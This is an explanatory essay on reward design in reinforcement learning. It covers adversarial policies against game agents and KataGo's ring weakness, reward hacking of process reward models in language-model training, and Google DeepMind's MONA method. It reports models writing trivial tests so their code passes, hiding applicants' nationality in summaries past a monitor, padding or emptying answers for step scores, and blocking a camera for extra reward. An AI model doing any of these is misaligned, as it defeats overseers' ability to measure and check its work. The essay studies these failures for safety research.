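Both studies chose tasks where an agent receives the outcome reward early and often. A drone lap takes about five or six seconds on a clear track, with rewards for gates along the way, and the simulated networks start out uncompromised. Bates and colleagues point out that agents may not reach the reward so easily in other tasks, and they don't claim that sparse rewards are better in general. OpenAI's Dota agents that were rewarded only for winning had a much harder task.

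Even in racing, drones trained on the outcome reward without an opponent were 11 to 13% slower per lap on clear tracks than those with the progress reward, and they never completed three laps on the complex track with obstacles. Training against an opponent solved both problems but was less steady. The two drones alternated in earning more reward as each adapted to the other, though all three training runs produced competitive drones. *Mastering the Art of the Game*, an NCSA article about the project, mentions thousands of simulations running in parallel, which is easy to arrange for a small drone but not for every task.

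In network defence, two of the three sparse rewards outperformed the dense rewards on average without extra training. Bates and colleagues trained agents on every reward function for the same number of steps, up to 2.5 million in the largest network. The third sparse reward, total loss, failed because it gave the agents too little to learn from, and more training might not have helped.

GT Sophy's training shows how detailed rewards can help. With rewards for progress, it learned to get round the track in a few hours and was faster than 95% of human players in Sony's data within a day or two. It then took at least nine more days to cut the last tenths of a second from its lap time. Detailed rewards may matter most in those first hours. Developers could start training a drone with the progress reward and gradually remove it, as OpenAI did with its simulated wrestlers' bonus for standing, but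 Pasumarti and colleagues didn't try this.

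## Go programs and simulated goalkeepers: exploitable without intermediate rewards

An agent rewarded only for the outcome has no incentive to chase points, but it may still have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. The studies of racing drones and network defence could easily have missed these, because nobody trained new adversaries against the finished agents. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) trained such adversaries against the simulated wrestlers and footballers from Bansal and colleagues' project. Those agents had finished their training on match results alone.

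### Opponents that win by lying down

Gleave and colleagues froze each finished agent, the victim, and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps. The adversary received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. It could play the victim as often as it needed to but could not inspect the victim's network. The victims had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps, so the adversary used less than 3% as many.

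In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. The adversarial blocker drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. In Kick and Defend, the adversarial goalkeeper never stands up either, yet it reliably beats the kicker.

To find out how the blocker was winning, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner by fixing its reading of the opponent's position at a typical starting value. They then compared the adversary with the normal blocker from the original project:

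| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

When the runner couldn't see its opponent, the normal blocker did better but the adversary almost always lost, so the adversary must have been winning through what the runner observed rather than by getting in the way. Strange behaviour alone wasn't enough, because opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass. In Kick and Defend, such opponents won as many as 30 to 50% of games, so the kickers were less reliable to begin with.

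The attack worked less well in Sumo, where an agent that lies down loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two victims, fewer than ordinary opponents did. The adversary also did poorly against the four-legged ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an ant is harder to confuse because its opponent controls only 15 of the numbers it observes, compared with 24 for a humanoid. But a four-legged body is also harder to unbalance, so the comparison doesn't show which difference protected the ants.

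### Whether the bonuses had really gone

According to Gleave and colleagues, the victims had received a dense reward only at the start of their training. The bonuses had faded to zero after at most 410 million steps, so even the shortest training run had about 270 million steps left in which only the result was rewarded. The goalkeepers in Kick and Defend kept two bonuses throughout training, but the victims in that game were the kickers.

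Habits from the early bonuses are a poor explanation for these defeats, even if some survived. The bonus in Sumo gave agents an extra reason to stay upright, but the Sumo victims lost by falling over.

Gleave and colleagues then tried to repair the runner by training it against the adversary. The adversary's win rate dropped from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its skill against the normal blocker. A runner that trained against both kept most of its skill, though the normal blocker now beat it 57% of the time instead of 48%. New adversaries beat both repaired runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original. These new adversaries had to trip the runner up, so the repair offered some protection against attacks that only confuse it.

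### What KataGo maximises

These agents may be weak evidence because they were mediocre athletes with a complicated training history. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human and has never received rewards for steps towards a win.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

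KataGo's creator, David Wu, gives its exact objective in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). KataGo searches through possible continuations for the move with the highest expected value of

sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

Here x is the final margin in points, so the first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The rest is a small reward for the size of the margin, where b is the width of the board and x₀ is the margin the network predicts when the search begins. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. Wu included the margin reward to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for games in which one side starts with extra stones.

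With c at 0.4, the term for the margin always lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so every win is worth more than 0.6 and every loss less than −0.6. KataGo would never choose a certain loss over a certain win, but it may give up some chance of winning for a larger margin. In an even position on a full-sized board, ten extra points are worth about 0.12, as much as raising the chance of winning by six percentage points.

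KataGo receives no reward during a game for capturing stones or holding territory. In training, its network also learns to predict which side will own each point at the end, but this only speeds up learning and isn't a reward. The network learns to predict the result of the game without discounting, so a win 200 moves away counts in full, and KataGo doesn't have a short horizon in the sense used for OpenAI Five.

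### The ring

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo. When searching ahead, each adversary used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. An untrained player would have lost almost every game, so each adversary started against an early version of KataGo. Once it won often enough, it moved on to later versions, and then to versions that searched more.

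The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was behind under the computer scoring rules it had trained on. After the researchers added a rule to prevent this, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They then repeated the attack against the protected version, and the new adversary found a much more serious weakness.

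It works by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. Wang and colleagues describe a typical game:

1. The adversary plays so badly that before move 10, KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 90%.
2. At move 20, the adversary starts a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. From move 74, the adversary slowly encloses the ring from the outside. This takes more than 100 moves.
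4. Until move 189, KataGo could still save the ring with a simple move that someone who had played for a few months might find. It plays elsewhere, and loses the ring and the game.

In most such games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it. Wu hypothesizes that the network counts a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information returns to where it started, so the network counts the same liberties several times and rates the ring as very safe.

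These are the results before and after KataGo's developers trained it to defend against the ring. A visit is roughly one position examined during the search for a move.

| Adversary | KataGo | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Before defensive training | No search | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| Original | Before defensive training | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 |
| Original | After defensive training | No search | 118 of 2,000 |
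| Retrained | After defensive training | 4,096 | 188 of 400 |
| Retrained | After defensive training | 100,000 | 7 of 40 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the original adversary still won 72% of 50 games against the undefended KataGo at ten million visits, a search that takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions where it had made its losing mistake, it chose a losing move in all five.

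The adversary is a poor Go player. It played over 2,300 games on a public server and received a beginner's ranking. A Go expert on the research team learned the adversary's trick from its games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on the same server.

### Could the points have been to blame?

KataGo falls into the trap because it misjudges the position, not because it is rewarded for a larger margin. If it were risking the game for points, its estimate of winning would fall, but the estimate stays above 99%. It also loses many points when it loses the ring, so both parts of its objective favour saving the ring.

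The margin term could still contribute indirectly to KataGo's vulnerability. When a program rewarded only for winning is far ahead, it gains nothing by choosing extra territory over a safe defensive move. Wang and colleagues noticed that an early version of KataGo often escaped an earlier form of the attack by making unnecessary defensive moves, even when other moves would have gained more points. The margin term discourages such moves because they gain fewer points.

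This can't be the main cause, though. Wu writes that most other Go programs trained by self-play have no reward for the margin, and people have used the ring to beat several of them, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt. Nobody seems to have retrained KataGo without that reward to see how much difference it makes.

### Three failed repairs

The defensive training in the table was light. From December 2022, about 0.08% of KataGo's practice games began from positions with a ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions that had trained on more of these positions, and also tested two other defences.

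Tseng and colleagues first attacked the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023. One adversary learned a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo then needs to capture a stone back, but can't because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The developer added examples of this attack and of a newer ring attack to KataGo's training, but Tseng and colleagues found another ring attack that beat the network from May 2024.

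For the next defence, they alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and a new adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo soon learned to beat each adversary over 95% of the time when it used 256 visits. It also remembered how to beat all the earlier ones, but it didn't become robust:

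| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring and gift positions in training, 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

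The separately trained adversary needed less than 5% as much computation as KataGo. It also used a ring, but one whose shape KataGo hadn't encountered in the nine rounds. A human player would find these rings only slightly different and about equally easy to defend against. KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular rings instead of the general idea. The defence did make attacks require more computation when KataGo searched a lot.

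The last attempted fix was a different kind of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, so its weakness to ring attacks could have been a side effect of that design. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached professional level but still lost to ring attacks. If Wu is right about the double counting, it must also happen in networks that aren't convolutional. The researchers consider self-play the most likely remaining cause.

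### Why self-play misses the ring

Self-play gives an agent practice only in situations that it and its copy bring about. Rings are very rare in normal Go, so KataGo had few chances to learn about them. But rarity is probably only part of the explanation, because both players judge the board with the same network. To punish the mistake, a copy would have to play over 100 moves that the network rates as hopeless to capture a group that it rates as safe, so its ratings don't favor starting. The two copies can therefore keep making the same mistake for millions of games without either losing because of it.

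To diversify KataGo's training, Wu varied the rules and board size, gave one side extra stones in 5% of games, and started another 5% with highly unusual openings. In 2.5% of positions, the program tried an alternative move to produce examples of how to answer it. But the opponent still shares the program's blind spots, as in OpenAI's randomised Dota games.

Some idealised forms of self-play reach an equilibrium in theory, but Czempin and Gleave point out that the proof requires each player to eventually find a best response to the other. A neural network may instead settle on a strategy that is best only among similar ones, or may be unable to represent the best response. The ring seems to be a failure of this kind.

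Cycling through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, is a separate problem that doesn't occur in every game. *GARIP* (2026) compares ordinary self-play with a method that steadies training by using a running average of the agent's past policies as a reference. It tests both in games including Connect Four, Othello, Animal Shogi and Hex, and measures how often newly trained opponents beat the finished agents. The reference helped in games where ordinary self-play cycled, but in a game without such cycling, ordinary self-play produced the agents that were hardest to exploit.

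### Training against many opponents

A copy of the agent may share its blind spots, so training against other opponents should help. Czempin and Gleave's method alternates between training a population of opponents against the agent and training the agent against all of them. In Laser Tag, larger populations generally gave more protection.

Their other test used Simple Push, in which a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and an attacker has to work it out by watching the defender. The players could send each other messages that had no direct effect on the game. New adversaries in the defender's role scored almost twice as much as the attacker's self-play partner had. When the attacker had trained against a population of opponents, adversaries no longer did better than the self-play partner. Two opponents were enough, and adding more brought no significant improvement.

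Both games are tiny compared with Go, where fully training every opponent would take an enormous amount of computation. KataGo's training had used the equivalent of over 15,000 days on a single graphics processor, and training 20 opponents for equally long would raise the total to more than 315,000.

The opponents in this method also have the same goal and differ only in their random starting point, so they may all miss the same unusual strategy. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent from 2019, trained in a league of agents with different objectives. Some, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in other agents, which then practised against the exploiters. An exploiter doesn't have to play well in general, so it can keep working on a strategy, like the ring, that an ordinary opponent would abandon.

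Wang and colleagues suggest that a league like AlphaStar's may be more robust than self-play, but they didn't test one. The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go are some evidence that exploiters alone aren't enough to make a program robust. In effect, KataGo trained against a series of them, and all of them used rings. Each adversary started from the previous one's network, which probably made them too similar. The adversary that found the two-stone gift started from a much earlier network, because Tseng and colleagues wanted it to explore more widely.

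Ding and colleagues tried a dedicated exploiter in 2022, in work that also appears in the thesis *Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their method, Nash-DQN-Exploiter, aims directly for an equilibrium. In six two-player video games, it performed much better against newly trained adversaries than two established methods, neural fictitious self-play and policy-space response oracles (PSRO). Both repeatedly train new strategies against mixtures of earlier ones.

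However, newer results suggest that self-play can do as well as such methods if researchers choose its settings carefully. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, carried out 7,000 training runs on five games with hidden information, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. PSRO and similar methods did no better than well-tuned self-play with standard algorithms such as PPO. Good settings seem to give the agent a stronger incentive than usual to keep its choices random, which makes sense in games where a predictable player loses. These games have millions of situations, far fewer than Go, and the study doesn't test whether the same settings would uncover something like the ring.

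### Measuring exploitability from below

Rudolph and colleagues could compare these methods because they calculated exploitability exactly, by computing the best response to each agent. This takes under two minutes per agent in their games but is impossible in Go, where researchers have to rely on trained adversaries. An adversary's results put a lower bound on exploitability, since the best response must do at least as well.

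If the players in Go take each colour equally often, the value of the game is a 50% chance of winning. KataGo won 2.7% of its games against the original adversary at 4,096 visits, so its exploitability was at least 47.3 percentage points out of a possible 50.

The same calculation is less informative after the defensive training. The retrained adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits, so KataGo won 53%, more than the value of the game. This doesn't formally show that KataGo was exploitable. But the adversary had learned a trick without learning to play Go well. A player that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against KataGo, so winning 47% is strong evidence that the weakness remained. Wang and colleagues therefore also check whether ordinary players can beat the adversary.

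Not knowing how to exploit an agent is very weak evidence that it is safe. After the defensive training, the original adversary won none of 400 games against a KataGo that used search, but after more training the adversary won almost half of its games. People had used KataGo to practise and to analyse games since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before their adversary did.

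A failed attack may only mean that the adversary's own training got stuck. In the nine-round experiment, three adversaries did relatively badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat. The last adversary beat all three versions, even when they searched a lot, so the earlier poor results didn't show that those versions were robust. In Laser Tag, the adversaries got worse on average after 20 million steps.

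Adversaries usually receive a reward only for winning, so they also face the problem that intermediate rewards were meant to solve. Wang and colleagues could train their adversary against weaker versions of KataGo first only because KataGo's developers had published its whole training history. Without such a history, an attacker might not find a weakness even if one existed.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which, instead of training an opponent, searches for game situations in which an agent plays badly. This is faster, but an opponent may not be able to bring about the situations it finds. Wang and colleagues built by hand a Go position that would be very unlikely to occur in a real game. A beginner could win it by following a simple rule, but KataGo loses it 40% of the time when playing against itself.

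## Step-by-step rewards for language models

Nobody seems to have noticed KataGo's weakness to rings until researchers trained an adversary to beat it. Training a language model can expose a fault in the reward without any opponent, because training makes high-scoring text more likely. If the scoring program overrates some kind of bad text, the model learns to write it, much as the boat learned to circle for points.

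Language models are given intermediate rewards for the same reasons as game-playing programs. A language model solves a maths problem by writing out its reasoning, which can run to thousands of words, and then an answer. An outcome reward, like a win-only reward, scores only the result. For example, it might be 1 if the answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. A process reward scores each step of the reasoning. The scores usually come from a second neural network, the process reward model, trained on examples of correct and incorrect steps.

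### Choosing answers and training on them

Process reward models work well for choosing among finished answers. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained one on steps that people had marked as right or wrong. They used it to pick the best of 1,024 answers that a language model had written to each problem in a standard maths test set. Its choices were right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer and 42.4% for a single attempt.

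Training a language model on the same scores can exploit the process reward model's errors more than picking from a fixed set of answers does. Picking doesn't change the language model, so only a few of the answers may happen to score higher than they should. During training, the language model changes to score higher, and it can produce more and more of these answers. The process reward model stays fixed while the language model trains against it, like the frozen wrestlers that Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against.

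### Why DeepSeek rewarded only the results

The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided process reward models when it trained its R1 reasoning models. Fixed rules gave R1-Zero, the simplest of these models, one reward for a correct answer and another for separating its reasoning from its answer. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

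DeepSeek tried a process reward model and gives three reasons for abandoning it. First, general reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps. Second, checking whether a step is correct is hard, since other models may label steps poorly and people can't label enough of them. Third, DeepSeek found that a learned reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, where the language model scores highly without doing what the designers want. Retraining the reward model to counter this takes extra computation and complicates training. DeepSeek adds that its failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

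The outcome reward probably succeeded because the model could already solve some problems. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and DeepSeek's method compares each answer's reward with the group average. If all 16 answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from the correctness reward. This happens about 7% of the time when each attempt has a 15.6% chance of success, but about 85% of the time when the chance is 1%. In DeepSeek's experiments, smaller models did not improve meaningfully on the AIME, which fits this explanation, though they also tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

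DeepSeek used learned reward models for qualities that rules can't check, such as helpfulness. It used them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of training, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. It also rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced the model's performance.

### Why adding up step scores invites padding

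Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards for all the steps, so a model can gain by writing more of them. Suppose a process reward model gives 0.8 to each good step in a solution, 0.6 to a harmless restatement of the problem and −0.9 to a mistake:

| Solution | Sum of scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Four good steps | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Four good steps and five restatements | 6.2 | 0.6 |
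| Ten restatements and a mistake | 5.1 | −0.9 |

If a solution's reward is the sum of its step scores, padding a correct solution with restatements almost doubles its reward, and a padded wrong solution earns more than a short correct one. The language model keeps the reward for every restatement, as OpenAI Five kept its reward for gold. If the reward is instead the lowest step score, padding never raises it, but a single mistake gives the whole solution a low reward.

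Cheng and colleagues compared these two ways of using the scores. In their lowest-score method, the worst step's score becomes the reward for that step and every step before it, and later steps receive 0. If three steps score 0.8, −0.9 and 0.7, the first two each receive −0.9 and the last receives 0. The idea is that the early steps led to the mistake and the later ones came too late to prevent it.

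They trained three language models on about 8,000 maths problems. The table gives average scores on five sets of competition problems:

| Reward in training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5 | 38.6 | 33.5 |
| Correct answers only | 48.3 | 43.8 | 40.6 |
| Lowest step score only | 49.3 | 45.6 | 40.3 |
| Lowest step score, plus answers to a tenth of the problems | 53.3 | 47.6 | 43.3 |

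With the scores summed instead, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the language model's average had dropped to around 30, well below where it started. The process reward model had given its highest scores to steps in which the language model thought about how to approach a problem. The language model's attempts at a solution contained mistakes and scored badly, so it learned to write the thinking and omit the solution.

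The lowest-score method is the best evidence here for process rewards, because it reached the same accuracy as the outcome reward in about 30% as many training steps. The combined reward's five-point lead for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is weaker evidence, because almost all of it comes from one test, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. On the other four tests, the lead averages about 0.6 points. But the combined reward also led for the other two models, with gains spread more widely across the tests.

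*Logs of PURE*, the published training records for this method, weaken the case against summing scores. When the researchers supplied correct answers to all 8,000 problems instead of 800, training on summed scores also stayed stable and reached an average of 51.2, compared with 50.9 for the lowest-score method with the same number of answers. The early collapse therefore seems to require both summed scores and too few known answers to check the model against.

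### The model keeps looking for faults

Using the lowest score delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Around training step 270, the step scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on step scores alone. The model had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. The process reward model scores each step without access to what follows, so its score for a greeting doesn't depend on whether the greeting is the whole reply.

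Taking the minimum step score may have made this easier, because an extra step can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. This removes the incentive to write too much but creates one to write too little. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent this failure, because a greeting doesn't contain the right answer.

Answer checkers can also reward bad responses. In another run with a combined reward, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores. At training step 361, the answer checker began to accept some very long, repetitive responses because they happened to reach the right answer. Training collapsed by step 365. The process reward model might have penalised the repetition, but its training examples didn't include any. Counting the repetitive responses as wrong did little good, since the language model learned to repeat itself in ways the researchers'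 repetition measure missed.

Cheng and colleagues suggest alternating between training the process reward model and training the language model, so that the reward model can learn from each new way the language model finds to exploit it. This may not be a lasting fix, because KataGo went through nine rounds of similar training and was still vulnerable to attacks that used new ring-shaped groups of stones.

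### Step rewards that cancel

Potential-based shaping can reward useful steps without rewarding padding. The potential could be the estimated chance that a solution will end in the right answer. Suppose this estimate starts at 0.3, rises to 0.5 after a useful step, stays there during a restatement and rises to 0.9 after another useful step. Ignoring discounting, the two useful steps receive rewards of 0.2 and 0.4, and the restatement receives 0.

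*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that the final potential must be zero here too, so the last step has to subtract 0.9. The step rewards in the example then add up to −0.3 whatever the model writes. If the scorer wrongly gives a bad solution a 99% chance of success, the last step subtracts that 0.99 as well.

Under this protection, every solution receives the same total reward when nobody knows the right answer, so the model can't learn to prefer any of them. Potential-based step rewards can therefore speed up learning from known answers but can't replace those answers. In the best runs in *Stop Summation*, 90% of the problems had no answer attached, and the model could learn from the step scores because they didn't cancel.

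Several recent methods use the potential-based formula, some more strictly than others. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) derives its step rewards from the probability that the reasoning hasn't yet gone wrong. *SHAPE* (2026) uses a discount factor that depends on the length of the reasoning, and reports better results on various benchmarks with much shorter answers. The guarantee probably doesn't cover *SHAPE*, because its discount factor is meant to change the model's preferences by making long-winded reasoning less rewarding. That may be a sensible goal, but it is the designer's choice and the theorem doesn't support it.

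The program Lean can check each step of a formal mathematical proof exactly, which removes the problem of a scorer that makes mistakes. But a valid step may still be useless. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) treats potential-based shaping only as a guide to what good step rewards should look like, because the ideal potential would be the true value of an unfinished proof, which the method doesn't assume is known.

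*P2S* (2026) averages the step scores instead of trying to make the rewards cancel. It gives later steps more weight so that the model can explore at first and correct early errors. An average doesn't grow just because the solution is longer, though a model could presumably still raise it by ending with a few steps that score well. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards that language models write for other agents, warns that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer attempts and delay finishing.

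*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) divided reasoning into steps in several ways and scored it with language models, fixed rules and measures of uncertainty. None of these methods gave a useful training signal for any of three model sizes on either of two datasets. Even when a plausible score existed, the one that suited linear algebra was very different from the one that suited logic. This supports DeepSeek's complaint that steps are hard to define and judge in general.

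### Making the horizon short on purpose

All these methods change how the step scores combine. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, instead cuts the model's planning horizon to a single step. OpenAI lengthened its Dota agent's horizon to get better plans, but Farquhar and colleagues worry that a capable model with a long horizon will find plans that people can't understand well enough to judge, including plans to tamper with its own reward.

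MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training favours the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where s is the current situation, r is the immediate reward and A is an overseer's approval. The overseer, who could be a person or another model, judges how useful the action will be later on. Nothing that happens after the action affects its reward. The model can still carry out a long plan, but it learns one only if the overseer thinks each step is a good idea when the model takes it.

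This is the same as setting the discount factor to 0, and it rules out potential-based shaping. With γ = 0, the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) becomes −Φ(s), which is the same for every action and so can't guide the model. Approval is a bonus that the model keeps, and the overseer's mistakes don't cancel later.

### Easy tests, coded summaries and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small tasks. In each comparison, the two methods received the same rewards and differed only in their horizon.

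In the coding task, a language model from Google's Gemini family first writes ten tests for a program and then writes the program. Another model rates the tests for correctness, and the program's reward is the share of the tests that it passes. The rating counts for only a tenth as much as the program's reward. If easier tests let the program pass 100% of them instead of 70%, the model gains 0.3 and loses at most 0.1 from a worse rating.

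With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. For instance, it might test only an empty list, where the right output is zero, and then write a program that always returns zero. With MONA, the reward for the program no longer influenced the choice of tests. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA models earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

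In the loan task, a model summarises an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan after reading only the summary. A monitor penalises any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but matched cash flow only 70% of the time.

The model with ordinary training learned to hide the nationality in its wording. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having very little debt for her income. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the model warned that she had little money left. The monitor detected almost none of this, and its average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the nationalities sharply reduced the accuracy of this model's decisions but had no effect on the MONA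 model.

The last task is a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole, which earns a reward of 1, and the game ends when the camera sees this. But an agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first for a second reward. Each ordinary step reduces the total reward by 0.01, so without discounting, the trick earns more than the intended solution if it takes fewer than about 100 extra steps. Agents with longer horizons learned the trick, but agents with a one-step horizon did not. When the approval was less accurate, the agent sometimes needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all.

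The results depend on the approval not using actual outcomes. In another version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the result of that decision served as the approval. The model again learned to hint at nationality, now through the summary's tone, because the frozen copy responded to that tone.

### What short-sightedness costs

A model trained with MONA will almost always earn less measured reward. In the loan task, a model that ignores nationality should be right at most about 70% of the time, while one that uses it could be right every time. The designers wanted to give up that accuracy. In the coding task, they lost only the reward that the ordinary model had earned by making its own tests easier.

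MONA loses performance when the overseer fails to recognise a good plan. Farquhar and colleagues mention move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a winning move that experts at first thought was a blunder. They think MONA would struggle to learn such a move. They don't recommend the method for current systems. They think relying on monitoring is safer with these systems than it will be with much more capable ones.

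In an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, the podcast host Daniel Filan questioned the example of move 37, because a strong player might have approved of it. Lee thought hard about the move when he saw it, and commentators found it unusual but not foolish. Other discoveries by Go programs make sense to people only after they look perhaps ten moves ahead. Filan proposed training a Go program with approval based on a good amateur's judgement of positions, to see how far the program could surpass the amateur.

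In theory, MONA produces an agent at least as good as an expert if the approval correctly predicts how well the expert would do after each action, because the agent chooses the action that would leave the expert in the best position. Designers could also let the agent look a few steps ahead, although more foresight doesn't always help. In a small example by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead ends up with 91, while one that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91.

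### Moving the burden of foresight to the overseer

MONA moves planning from the training process to the overseer. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that this may not remove the danger. In Filan's summary of the argument, an overseer who imagines the future can make the same mistake as a reward function. Suppose a model writes the opening of a book. The overseer approves it, foreseeing that the book will sell well but not that it will turn into propaganda. This approval rewards the model for the first step of a harmful plan.

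Lindner accepts that such a plan could be optimal even under MONA, but argues that training is much less likely to find it. The first steps of a reward hack usually look odd and don't help with the task, so an overseer will tend to rate them slightly lower than sensible steps, even without knowing what is wrong with them. He also argues that an overseer doesn't have to be as capable as the model, because people can judge good ideas they couldn't have come up with.

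This is a plausible reply when the overseer either can't foresee the high reward or understands how the model would get it. Filan raises the case in between, where the overseer correctly predicts a good result but misses the bad way of reaching it. For example, the overseer might expect a company set up by the model to be profitable without realising that it will make its money dishonestly. Lindner thinks this case is rare, but agrees that it could arise if the overseer relied on a prediction market. Traders who spotted the trick would bet on the high reward without explaining where it came from.

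The coding task also shows how much MONA depends on the overseer's preferences. Trivial tests can be correct, so a rating based only on correctness would give the model no reason to avoid them. Lindner believes the rating model also scored more thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions didn't ask for this. The researchers did not test a rating without that preference. He also says nobody would train a coding agent this way, and that he would most like to see the method tried in realistic settings. In both language-model tasks, the model took only two steps, and in the coding task the researchers had told it to program badly to leave room for improvement.

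MONA doesn't prevent a model from exploiting the reward within a single step. In the coding task, a model could write a program that listed the expected output for each test, and the researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. MONA also might not have stopped the model in *Stop Summation* from thinking about problems without solving them. Each thinking step scored well on its own, so a model trained to maximize only the immediate reward could have kept producing them.
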